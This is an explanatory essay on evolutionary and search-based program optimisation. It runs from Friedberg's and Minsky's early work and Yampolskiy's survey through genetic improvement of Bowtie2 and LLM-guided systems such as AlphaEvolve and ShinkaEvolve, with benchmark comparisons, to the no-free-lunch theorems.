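The argument is easier to assess in symbols. Let A be a complete search procedure, including its representation, variation operators and stopping rule. Given an objective f and some random numbers r, it returns a solution:

s = A(f, r).

If the planner runs it on one week's jobs and then on the next week's, the results are

s₁ = A(f₁, r₁),

s₂ = A(f₂, r₂).

The second line uses nothing from the first run, so the expected quality of the second schedule is the same as it would have been without that run. If a better scheduler is one we can expect to produce better schedules on new problems, then running A any number of times does not produce one.

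This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to A, not to s. If the candidates are programs, s could itself be a better scheduler, or in principle a program that reasons well. The rules of natural selection changed very little as its products went from bacteria to human brains, though sexual recombination was one of the few exceptions. To rule out the evolutionary route, sceptics also have to show that a search with fixed rules is unlikely to find such a program. Their main evidence is that small random changes work badly on programs.

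### Friedberg's programs and Minsky's explanation

Richard Friedberg, then a second-year medical student, was one of the first people to try this, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*. In the method he published in 1958, a computer tried many programs and recorded which succeeded. For each location in the program, it came to favour the instruction that had most often appeared there in successful programs.

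The programs had 64 instructions and ran on a very simple simulated computer. A typical task was to read two bits from storage and record whether both were 1. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the method learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about 1,000 times as long as drawing a new random program every time.

A search can do worse than chance if its steps are too small. Minsky observed that in difficult problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. The search space then consists mostly of flat regions, which Minsky called mesas, and a search that takes small steps wanders on one of them without gaining information. In a mild example from the Royal Road experiments, flipping one bit at a time took about 301 evaluations to complete a block of eight, while drawing eight new random bits each time would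 take 256 on average.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose one program in 1,000 works, and the search has to make 50 small changes on average before reaching one that behaves differently. Drawing programs at random would need about 1,000 trials, and the search about 50,000. Minsky therefore thought that the main difficulty in hard problems was usually finding any significant peak at all, rather than escaping a local optimum.

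Minsky also blamed the way the method rewarded instructions. Many decisions contribute to a run's success or failure, and the credit-assignment problem is to determine which of them deserve credit. Giving every decision an equal share works only if the decisions are largely independent, and instructions in a program are not. An instruction to store a result is useful only if the instructions before it calculated that result correctly. Minsky argued that credit should go to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines.

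In their follow-up paper, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared machines with and without instruction scoring and concluded that scoring could help. Minsky disagreed. After several changes, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the method still did slightly worse than chance. Minsky thought each change had helped only by making the search take larger steps, and so behave more like random drawing. The comparison does show that scoring was better than no scoring in those machines, but performance below chance is hardly evidence of useful learning.

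Dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty did work. Minsky concluded that a learning system needs a graded series of problems, each solvable by combining methods from earlier ones. The only alternatives were "advanced resources, given initially", or exploration on a scale perhaps found only in the history of life.

These criticisms did not rule out search in general. Minsky expected some trial and error to remain in any problem too complicated to analyse completely, and noted that hill climbing might still work if a different rule decided which candidates count as similar. The mesas depend on this rule, and Friedberg used a poor one.

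### Evolution without foresight

Yudkowsky's objection concerns how a search chooses what to try next. In the 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, two characters who have never seen an intelligence argue about whether the first humans could design things faster than evolution. When the sceptic asks for one reason, the other answers "abstraction", which lets a brain learn about parts of the search space it hasn't searched. For example, an engineer who understands why one bridge collapsed can reject thousands of other designs without building them, whereas natural selection has to test each variant.

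Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are very efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to produce energy. They are rare because it is hard to get from a fixed limb to a wheel through intermediate forms that are each useful. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel and correct likely problems before making anything.

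Even when useful steps exist, selection is slow. If a new mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage of s, its chance of eventually spreading to the whole population is about 2s, and this takes about

2 ln(N)/s

generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3% and 500,000 individuals, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading, and needs about 875 generations. Independent mutations can spread at the same time. But if a second mutation is useful only in the presence of the first, the first has to become common before selection can favour the second. A machine with many interdependent parts therefore takes a long series of such steps.

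These figures describe animals and plants, and search programs can avoid much of the delay. For example, an evolution strategy can make the best candidate the parent of the entire next generation. Annealing and large neighbourhood search can also cross gaps, but they have no information about what is on the other side, so a jump that needs many correct changes at once will rarely succeed.

Yudkowsky expects selection to get stuck where an engineer could use foresight and abstraction to continue, and he expects the reverse to be rare. That is plausible for machines with many interdependent parts. It fits less well with the hot-water nozzle, where a blind search beat every known design. Foresight depends on the designer's theories, so a blind search can do better where those theories are poor and designs are easy to test.

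### Why nobody evolves software

On 1 April 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy joked online that Google was laying off programmers because it would evolve its software instead. Some journalists took the joke seriously and asked for interviews. He then looked for an explanation of why people don't evolve software, found none, and wrote *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018).

Yampolskiy asked whether anyone had evolved a non-trivial program from scratch and without human help. He counts a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" rules out starting from an earlier version but allows the use of existing libraries. He reviewed the field's best-known results and found no example. The results that researchers had described as competitive with human work were optimisations of particular things.

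A 2017 system that its developers presented as an "AI Programmer" took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". Yampolskiy concedes that singling out this system may be unfair, but considers it typical. An earlier review by Woodward and Bai found no evolved program with more than two nested loops.

Yampolskiy considers ten possible explanations:

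| Possible explanation | Yampolskiy's assessment |
|---|---|
| Researchers programmed the algorithms wrongly | Very unlikely, since thousands of people have tried |
| The algorithms leave out something essential about evolution | Those who believe this should add it and show that it works |
| Fitness functions for complex software are too hard to write | Perhaps the "Achilles heel", but human programmers face the same problem |
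| Some programs never stop running | A time limit deals with this |
| Tests cannot prove a program correct | People rarely prove their own programs correct either |
| Evolved programs satisfy the specification but not its purpose | Human software often does the same |
| Simulated environments are too simple | Doubtful, since the internet and virtual worlds are complex |
| Computers are too slow | Very likely |
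| Small changes cannot lead to good software | Possible, but it would make the aims of genetic programming unattainable |
| Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete | An extraordinary claim, which would require ruling out everything else |

Yampolskiy settles on lack of computing power as the explanation, but also concludes that hill climbing fails because the space of working programs is very large and discrete. Faster machines will eventually solve the problem if computing power is the only obstacle, but they will help far less if useful programs are not connected by small improvements. In that case, researchers need a different way to generate candidates. Friedberg's results favour the second explanation, because the search did worse than random drawing with the same amount of computing.

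Yampolskiy resists the second explanation partly because it seems to imply that natural selection could not have produced species either. That doesn't follow, because genomes and programs respond differently to change. Woodward and Bai, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argue that computer code is less robust than genetic code. Small changes could therefore lead to new species but not to new software.

The reply about fitness functions is also weak. Human programmers often start from vague specifications, but they can ask questions, guess what a customer wants and notice when a request makes no sense. A search that receives only a score can't do any of this, so it is affected much more by the difficulty of writing a good objective. A complex environment doesn't solve the problem unless something in it rewards the intermediate steps towards useful software.

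Yampolskiy concluded that people were unlikely to evolve a dangerously intelligent program through genetic programming. An advanced AI might supply the missing fitness function, but genetic programming would then be a product of AI rather than its cause. He made an exception for evolving the designs and settings of neural networks, which he still considered "a strong possibility" for creating general AI.

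### Improving programs that already work

Requiring a program to come from scratch excludes genetic improvement, the most successful use of genetic programming on real software. Genetic improvement starts with a program that people have written and searches for small changes that make it better. The search takes most of the design from the original program and checks new versions against that program's output.

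William Langdon and Mark Harman of University College London applied genetic programming to Bowtie2, a program of more than 50,000 lines that matches short pieces of DNA to a reference genome. They evolved lists of edits rather than whole programs. *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming* reports a version that was 70 times faster on average and gave slightly better matches. They tested it on sequences that the search had not used, but these came from the same type of scanner and were also 36 bases long.

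The gain was much smaller on other data. *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing* (Langdon, 2015) tested the evolved version on public benchmarks with sequences of 100 to 400 bases. The evolved version was 27% faster on average but gave about 2% fewer correct matches on the longest sequences. Langdon notes that the original program was not designed for the short sequences used in the search, which left more room for improvement there.

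The evolved version differed from the original in only seven places. Over the next two and a half years, Bowtie2's developers made three of the same changes, apparently without knowing about the evolved version. Langdon added the other four to their latest release, which made that release faster too. This is good evidence that the search found changes expert programmers would want, and the search took only about one day of processor time. It does not show that the search was better at programming than the developers, since they also improved the program's accuracy over the same period.

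In *Genetically Improved CUDA C++ Software* (2014), Langdon and Harman made expert-written code for graphics processors more than six times faster. In *Improving CUDA DNA Analysis Software with Genetic Programming* (2015), Langdon, Lam and colleagues combined evolved changes with new hand-written code to make one critical part of a DNA program more than 100 times faster.

Random edits to real software can therefore be useful, which counts against the view that programs are too fragile to evolve. But the successes also fit the sceptics' main argument. People had already written a working program, chosen speed as the goal and selected the data, and the 70-fold gain shrank to 27% when the data changed.

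### Can the limits themselves change?

People also think within limits they didn't choose. Yudkowsky points out that humans developed agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. Fixed low-level rules need not prevent progress, as long as the system can store what it learns and build on it. Procedure A, as defined above, stores nothing between runs.

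People can also notice that they are solving the wrong problem. The workshop's planner might think of buying a second machine, as NASA's engineers rewrote their antenna objective when the orbit changed. A search over job orders cannot change its problem in this way. A system that could revise its own objective and representation would still have some fixed rules, as every computer program does, but they would constrain it much less.

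One way to loosen the limits is to make search procedures the candidates. Let F score a procedure by the average quality of the schedules it finds on a set of sample problems. Then

A′ = A(F, r)

is a new search procedure, and the planner can use it instead of A from next week. The earlier argument no longer applies, because the result of one run now affects the next. Researchers have already done part of this by using genetic programming to evolve its own variation operators. It is expensive, since each evaluation involves at least one complete search, and people still choose F and the sample problems. A′ may also be better at scheduling without being better at finding further search procedures. The fixed-frame argument is therefore right about most metaheuristics as people use them, but it doesn't show that search can never improve itself.

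### What language models have changed

The objections to blind variation are much weaker when a language model proposes the changes. A History of AI, an online history of the field, says that random mutations almost always break a program, whereas language models can change code and keep it working. A model can rewrite several connected lines at once, which gives the search a different neighbourhood, a change Minsky thought might help. It can also read an error message and work out which part of the program to change, so the search no longer has to spread credit or blame over every instruction.

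Language models can also write programs that would take a person more than an hour, so Yampolskiy's survey no longer describes what automatic programming can do. The survey still applies to evolution from scratch, because language models learned from large amounts of human-written code and so are, in Minsky's terms, advanced resources given initially.

The objections about who sets the limits are largely unaffected. People usually still choose the objective and the tests, and a search that uses a language model often leaves the model unchanged. In the experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, for example, the agent doing the rewriting stayed the same.

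## The case for letting a language model propose the changes

Some researchers accept most of the criticism of blind mutation but still think evolving programs can work. They keep the loop of scoring and selecting programs and have a large language model write the new ones. This method, LLM-guided program search, has produced new mathematics and faster software. It is less clear how much the search contributed to these results and how much the model did.

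### How the search works

Suppose the delivery planner wants a program that finds short tours in any town. The planner supplies a description of the task, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which runs a program on some sample towns and returns the average driving time. The starting program always drives to the nearest unvisited customer. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one or more programs from an archive of earlier ones, usually favouring those with good scores.
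2. Put their code and scores into a prompt, along with the task description and any error messages, and ask the language model for a better program.
3. Run the new program on the sample towns and score it. A program that crashes or leaves out a customer fails.
4. Add the program to the archive if it scores well enough.

For the town with four customers, the starting program gives A-B-D-C, which takes 54 minutes. Suppose the model adds a 2-opt routine that improves the tour before returning it. The new program then finds the best tour, which takes 50 minutes, and goes into the archive. Such a routine might be 20 lines long, and it does nothing useful until nearly all of them are right, so random mutation would be very unlikely to produce it. A language model can write it in one step because it has learned from many programs that contain 2-opt.

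If every prompt used the best program so far, the archive would soon fill with near-copies, much as a genetic algorithm can converge too early. Many systems therefore split the archive into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Another technique, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, can use both techniques, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

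### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Language models often write plausible things that are false, which makes them unreliable for mathematics on their own. Google DeepMind (2023) dealt with this in FunSearch by testing every program the model wrote and building only on those that worked. The company reported that its discoveries were the first made with a language model on open problems in the mathematical sciences.

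One of these problems concerns cap sets. In a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap round at the edges, a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. The largest cap set on a 3 × 3 grid has four points, but nobody knows the maximum in high dimensions. FunSearch evolved a function that gave each point a priority, and a fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues report in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that this produced larger cap sets than the best known constructions.

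FunSearch evolved single functions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that can evolve whole codebases. The new system uses a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger model to suggest better ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. The reduction grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices take 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, which is about 10% fewer.

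The language model rewrote a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, rather than writing this method directly. Over 15 successive mutations, it changed the program's loss function, starting values and other parts. The discovery therefore combined an evolutionary search over programs with a gradient search over numbers.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. The rule it found for scheduling data-centre jobs had been in use for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used by Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The operation therefore presumably accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, so the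 search slightly sped up the training of the kind of model it depends on.

On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports later uses in chip design, databases, genetics and logistics. On a problem close to the delivery problem, FM Logistic made its routing 10.4% more efficient than its previous solutions, which were already heavily optimised.

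People still do much of the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator, and so decides what counts as an improvement. Google DeepMind could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

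### What informed edits change

Advocates claim that a language model removes the main weakness of blind mutation because it can work out which changes are likely to help. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, describe this as replacing random bit-flipping with informed, language-based reasoning. They developed CodeEvolve, an open-source search similar to AlphaEvolve. In their records of three mathematical problems, between 86% and 94% of the model's edits covered at least 80% of the parent program, which is unusually large for a mutation.

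A random change of that size would effectively produce a new random program. But the model's attempts to refine a parent from the best quarter of the population succeeded about one time in eight on two of the problems. Language models can therefore make much larger changes than random mutation can without losing what works in the parent.

Error messages also help a model repair its programs. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on contest programming problems. When a program had passed only some of its tests and the prompt included error messages and the result of each test, the model's next version passed them all 52% of the time. This fell to 36% when the prompt gave only the total score and the number of tests passed. However, the effect on scores at the end of the run was too small to distinguish from noise.

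This is good evidence that language models propose much better changes than chance, but it doesn't show that the rest of the search is useful. The planner could ask a model for a good tour program, and the first answer might well include 2-opt. To find out what the search adds, researchers have to compare it with simpler ways of using the same model.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in 2025, is an open-source search designed to need few evaluations. Each prompt contains a parent program and some "inspiration" programs from the archive. The system has tens of settings, divides its programs among islands, can switch between several language models, and can reject new programs that are too similar to old ones.

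Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether all this helps. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that each fit in a single file of Python:

- Independent sampling sends the same prompt to the model up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs at a time. From the second round on, each prompt includes three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. After ten rounds, the method starts again from nothing.

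Neither method favours programs with better scores until it chooses the final one. All three searches used Gemini 2.5 models, received the same minimal prompts and had a budget of $20 per problem. The nine problems came from AlphaEvolve's original tests. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are the results for four of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's for reference:

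| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest total radius | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Place 11 points in a triangle of area 1 so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Place 16 points with the lowest ratio of largest to smallest distance (squared) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
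| Fit the most equal spheres around another in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and it had more expert guidance. Such advantages can matter a lot, as they did in the sphere problem, where mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592 spheres and none of the $20 searches came close. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often build such an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one.

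The simple methods were also faster. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can write and test many programs at once. Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten contest programming problems, and independent sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve at designing scaffolds for language models.

The prompt can make one search look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert hints, such as placing circles of different sizes at the corners and edges. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. But the expert prompt made both sampling methods worse, perhaps because its developers wrote it to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

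The largest gain came from reformulating one of the nine problems. The problem is to find a function that, together with its Fourier transform, stops being negative as early as possible. The searches build the function from a few polynomial terms and adjust their coefficients. The best earlier result was 0.3523, where lower is better, and AlphaEvolve and all three $20 searches improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. All three searches then reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the previous one. The extra terms, like the second machine in the workshop, were outside the search space until people added them.

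The experiment ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because more runs would have been expensive, so luck could have decided some of the close results. An archive might also become more useful in longer runs. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and cite later work in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, in experiments costing hundreds of dollars each. Their results are unlikely to reflect hostility to ShinkaEvolve, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research there as an intern.

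### Revising one program or keeping an archive

Every archived program in a prompt uses tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A search with a fixed token budget can show the model more examples or make more attempts, but not both. Xu and colleagues therefore gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about $4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted every call to the model against that budget.

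They used 40 problems from past programming contests, collected in a benchmark called ALE-Bench. One asks for a program that plans a camera car's patrol route, which is much like the delivery planner's task. A search could see its results on five public test cases, but its score came from hidden ones. These are the averages for four of the methods:

| Method | How it works | Programs tested per problem | Score |
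|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | Writes a program, revises it over five more turns, then starts again from nothing | 54 | 1,560 |
| Sequential refinement | Keeps revising in a single chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| Best-of-N | Writes a new program every time and never revises | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | Uses an archive | 27 | 1,402 |

Independent refinement scored 158 points above the port (the researchers' own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve) and 133 above best-of-N. Best-of-N scored lower even though it tested far more programs, so revising programs in response to test results helped.

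Inspiration programs from the archive filled 46% of each prompt the port used to request a change, which is one reason it tested so few programs. The port also gained less from each program it tested. In another test, Xu and colleagues gave it twice as many tokens as their own method, FlashEvolve. The port tested 47 programs to FlashEvolve's 39, but still scored 108 points lower.

FlashEvolve also makes short attempts at revision, but most later attempts start from the best program found so far. Although building on the best earlier candidates is the central idea of evolutionary search, it brought no clear benefit here. FlashEvolve scored 18 points below independent refinement, a difference well within the noise, so starting again from nothing worked about as well.

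The comparison still supports search, but a much simpler kind than ShinkaEvolve's, because independent refinement is essentially hill climbing with random restarts, in which a language model chooses the next step. In the Royal Road experiments, a simple hill climber similarly beat a genetic algorithm on a problem designed to suit crossover. Gideoni and colleagues also found that independent sampling was roughly competitive with ShinkaEvolve and that sequential sampling was better.

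There are several reasons for caution about the size of the gap:

- The port differs from the original. It uses a single language model and a cruder measure of similarity between programs, and it has to write its own starting program from the same budget. On one problem this took almost half the tokens.
- The port gained another 54 points when its budget doubled, so 600,000 tokens may be too few for an archive to pay off.
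- The choice of language model affects the result. With GPT-5.2, independent refinement beat best-of-N by 78 points. With Gemini 3 Flash, the five methods tested all finished within 42 points of one another, although the port was not among them.

More elaborate methods can also do better than simple refinement. On ten of the problems, with Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $5 per run, independent refinement scored 1,566, while the agent produced by Srikanth and colleagues' eight-day rewriting experiment scored 1,790. The $5 limit does not include the cost of finding that agent.

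### CodeEvolve's ablations

The strongest evidence for elaborate searches comes from ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. Assumpção and colleagues compared three versions of CodeEvolve on nine mathematical problems, several of which Gideoni and colleagues also used. The full version has islands, an archive, inspiration programs and prompts that evolve along with the programs. The "naive" version runs only a basic evolutionary loop. The third version sends the model the same initial prompt and program every time, which is close to independent sampling.

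The full version found the best solution on all nine problems and had the best average on seven. The naive version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it at packing 26 circles into a square. Only the full version beat AlphaEvolve's published result for 32 circles. Other tests on the 32-circle problem suggested that several parts of CodeEvolve mattered. For example, it beat AlphaEvolve when each island exchanged programs with two neighbours, but not when the islands were isolated or all exchanged programs with one another.

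These results seem to contradict the finding that simple sampling is about as good as ShinkaEvolve. The language model may explain part of the difference. CodeEvolve's ablations used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. With this model, the best of three ShinkaEvolve runs on the 26-circle problem reached only 2.61551, compared with 2.63598 with Gemini 2.5 in the $20 experiment. CodeEvolve reached 2.63598 with the small model. A better search may therefore make up for a weaker model, although the two ShinkaEvolve experiments also differed in their prompts and settings.

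But the ablations leave out the main alternative, repeatedly revising one program and then starting again, which did best on the contest problems. Assumpção and colleagues also compared the versions by number of evaluations, which favours a search with long prompts because the extra tokens don't count. They ran each version only three times, and the developers appear to have chosen CodeEvolve's default settings using the same problems. Tests on new problems would show whether the advantage extends beyond them.

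### A genetic algorithm without a language model

Every method in these comparisons uses a language model, so they don't show how a language model compares with ordinary mutation. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) made that comparison at IBM while looking for quantum error-correcting codes, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are prone to errors. An error-correcting code spreads k protected qubits over n physical ones. Its distance, d, is the smallest number of qubits that errors must affect to change the stored information undetected. A code with distance 2 can detect an error in one qubit, but correcting it requires a distance of at least 3. A good code needs both a large k and a large d.

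The IBM search evolved Python programs that generate codes of many sizes, beginning with about 300 lines that already contained several strategies. For the comparison, a plain genetic algorithm evolved programs in the same representation. Its mutations changed numbers and loop limits, and copied, deleted, combined or reordered blocks of code. The researchers took the largest k that each search found at eight sizes and added them up:

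| Search | Evaluations | Total of the largest k values |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language model, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |
| Genetic algorithm on the same programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |

The genetic algorithm scored 47% more than the language model, using about a fifteenth as many evaluations as the first campaign. Its score is an average over five runs, which varied little. The theoretical maximum for k is half of n, which would give a total of 1,080, so the genetic algorithm's score was almost the highest possible.

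However, the genetic algorithm's codes were useless for correcting errors. The total score doesn't take distance into account, and every code that contributed to the genetic algorithm's score had a distance of 2 or less. The language model's programs produced codes with distances of up to 12. This comparison is also unfair to the genetic algorithm, because Cruz-Benito and colleagues never gave it any information about distance. The language model's search received distance estimates, although in the early campaigns they were up to 12 times too high. At first, it also settled on a family of codes with distance 2.

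The researchers credit the language model with a kind of insight that such random edits could not have produced. The model identified that the best code so far kept two variables separate and wrote a strategy that always did so, which raised the program's score by 40%. But every code in this family had a distance of 2 or 4. Although the insight was real, it mostly helped the search increase k, and the genetic algorithm did that better without it.

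The experiment shows that blind edits to programs can work extremely well when people have written a good starting program, each evaluation is quick and the objective is simple. This result counts against the broad claim that program search needs a language model, but it doesn't show that a genetic algorithm would find better quantum codes. To test that, the researchers would have to give both searches the same accurate measure of k and d together.

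### What comparison would settle the dispute

Xu and colleagues tried several search methods with three different language models, but they didn't test random edits. They ran the archive-based searches only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A more decisive experiment would test each of three sources of changes (random edits, a weak language model and a strong one) with each of three search methods (independent sampling, refinement with restarts, and an archive). All nine combinations would start from the same program and use the same representation, evaluator and problems.

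If scores depended mostly on what proposed the changes, whatever the search method, most of the improvement would be due to the model. If an archive helped the weak model much more than the strong one, that would explain why CodeEvolve's ablations disagree with the other studies. Archives would then probably matter less as models improve. If random edits with an archive did as well as a language model, the advocates' main claim would be wrong for that kind of problem.

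The comparison would have to count all the resources each search uses, including tokens and the time spent running programs. Random edits take almost no compute to generate, so a genetic algorithm can run far more evaluations when each one is quick. The researchers would also need to report scores at several budgets, some much larger than 600,000 tokens, in case archives help only in long runs.

Giving every method the same prompt wouldn't ensure a fair test, since ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt helped it but made the sampling methods worse. Each method's developers could instead tune it on practice problems with equal resources, then leave it unchanged for the real test. The test problems should be newer than the language models' training data, so that a model can't succeed by reproducing a published solution. Xu and colleagues did this in one experiment, using ten contests held after their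 model's stated knowledge cutoff. Their FlashEvolve beat the ShinkaEvolve port there, but its lead over best-of-N was too small to be reliable.

Each combination would also need more runs. With three runs per method, Xu and colleagues could detect differences of about 61 points over the 40 contest problems. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference of 30 points would take about 12 runs. At $4 per problem per run, each combination that uses a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost roughly $1,900, or $19,000 with ten times as many tokens.

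A further test would let the language model change the formulation of a problem while people kept the goal fixed. In the Fourier problem, for example, the model could add polynomial terms, but an independent checker would still verify that the function met the original conditions. People added those terms in the $20 experiment, and this improved the result more than any of the searches did.

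## Can one search method be good at every problem?

Simulated annealing worked well for dividing a microprocessor between two chips but very badly for tours with random distances. None of the other methods described so far was best at everything either. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no method can be best when all possible objective functions are given equal weight. This "no-free-lunch" theorem doesn't rule out a generally intelligent system, as some people think it does, because the problems people care about don't resemble an equal mixture of all possible problems.

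### The 1997 theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compare any two search methods, a₁ and a₂, after the same number of evaluations, m. For every possible sequence y of m values,

Σ_f P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, a₂).

The sum covers every objective function f, and P(y | f, m, a) is the probability that method a finds the sequence of values y when it searches f. Across all functions, the two methods therefore find each sequence equally often. Any measure of success that depends only on those values, such as the best one found, has the same average for both.

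The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many candidates and finitely many possible values, as in any search on a digital computer.
- The search is black-box, which excludes exact solvers that use the driving times to rule out many tours at once.
- Only evaluations of new candidates count. Annealing often returns to old ones, so if repeats counted, it would do worse on average than going through the candidates in alphabetical order.
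- Computing time doesn't count.
- Every objective function has the same weight in the average.

Under these conditions, a method that beats random search on some functions must do worse than random search on the rest. Even a program that looks for the highest value by always moving to the lowest neighbour does as well on average as hill climbing.

### Three candidates and eight functions

The smallest useful example has three candidates, A, B and C, each worth 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objective functions. One search method always evaluates A, B and C in that order. Another starts with A, then goes to B if A scored 1 and to C if A scored 0.

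| Values of A, B, C | Values in the order the fixed method finds them | Values in the order the adaptive method finds them |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The adaptive method finds a 1 sooner in the second row and later in the third. Otherwise the two methods do equally well. Each produces all eight possible sequences exactly once, so each has found a 1 in four of the eight cases after one evaluation, in six after two and in seven after three. Every other method has the same chances of 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8.

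The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose there are |X| candidates and |Y| possible values, and a method has evaluated m candidates. The functions that fit the results so far can take any values at the other |X| − m candidates, so there are |Y|^(|X|−m) of them. Whichever of the remaining candidates the method picks next, one in |Y| of these functions has any given value there. The results so far therefore provide no guidance, and each sequence of m values comes from the same number of functions for every method. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of methods that don't, so its average is the same too.

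In such a mixture of functions, a candidate's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores. A planner who had timed a thousand good tours that all went to A first would have no reason to expect the next tour that goes to A first to be good.

The theorem doesn't support the inventors of animal-inspired methods who cite it. A new method performs the same as the old ones when averaged over all possible problems, so its inventor still has to explain which problems it suits and why. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suspect that many papers would never appear if researchers had to explain how their methods got round the theorem.

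### When the averages are equal

In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that rearranging any function's values among the candidates always gives a function that is also in the set.

The four-digit lock described earlier, which only opens or stays shut, is an example. There are 10,000 possible functions, one for each winning combination, and moving the winning value to another combination always gives another of the 10,000. No order of trying the combinations is better than any other. With |X| candidates, of which n are winners, every method needs

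(|X| + 1)/(n + 1)

evaluations on average to find the first winner, or about 5,000 for the lock. If the lock also shows how many digits are right, most rearrangements of the scores don't correspond to any possible lock. The set is then no longer closed, and a search can use the scores.

Closed sets are rare. With three candidates worth 0 or 1, the functions fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain, and a closed set must include all or none of each group. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are therefore closed, or about 6%. With eight candidates, the share is roughly one in 10⁷⁴ (Igel and Toussaint, 2003, *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*), and it shrinks extremely fast as the search space grows.

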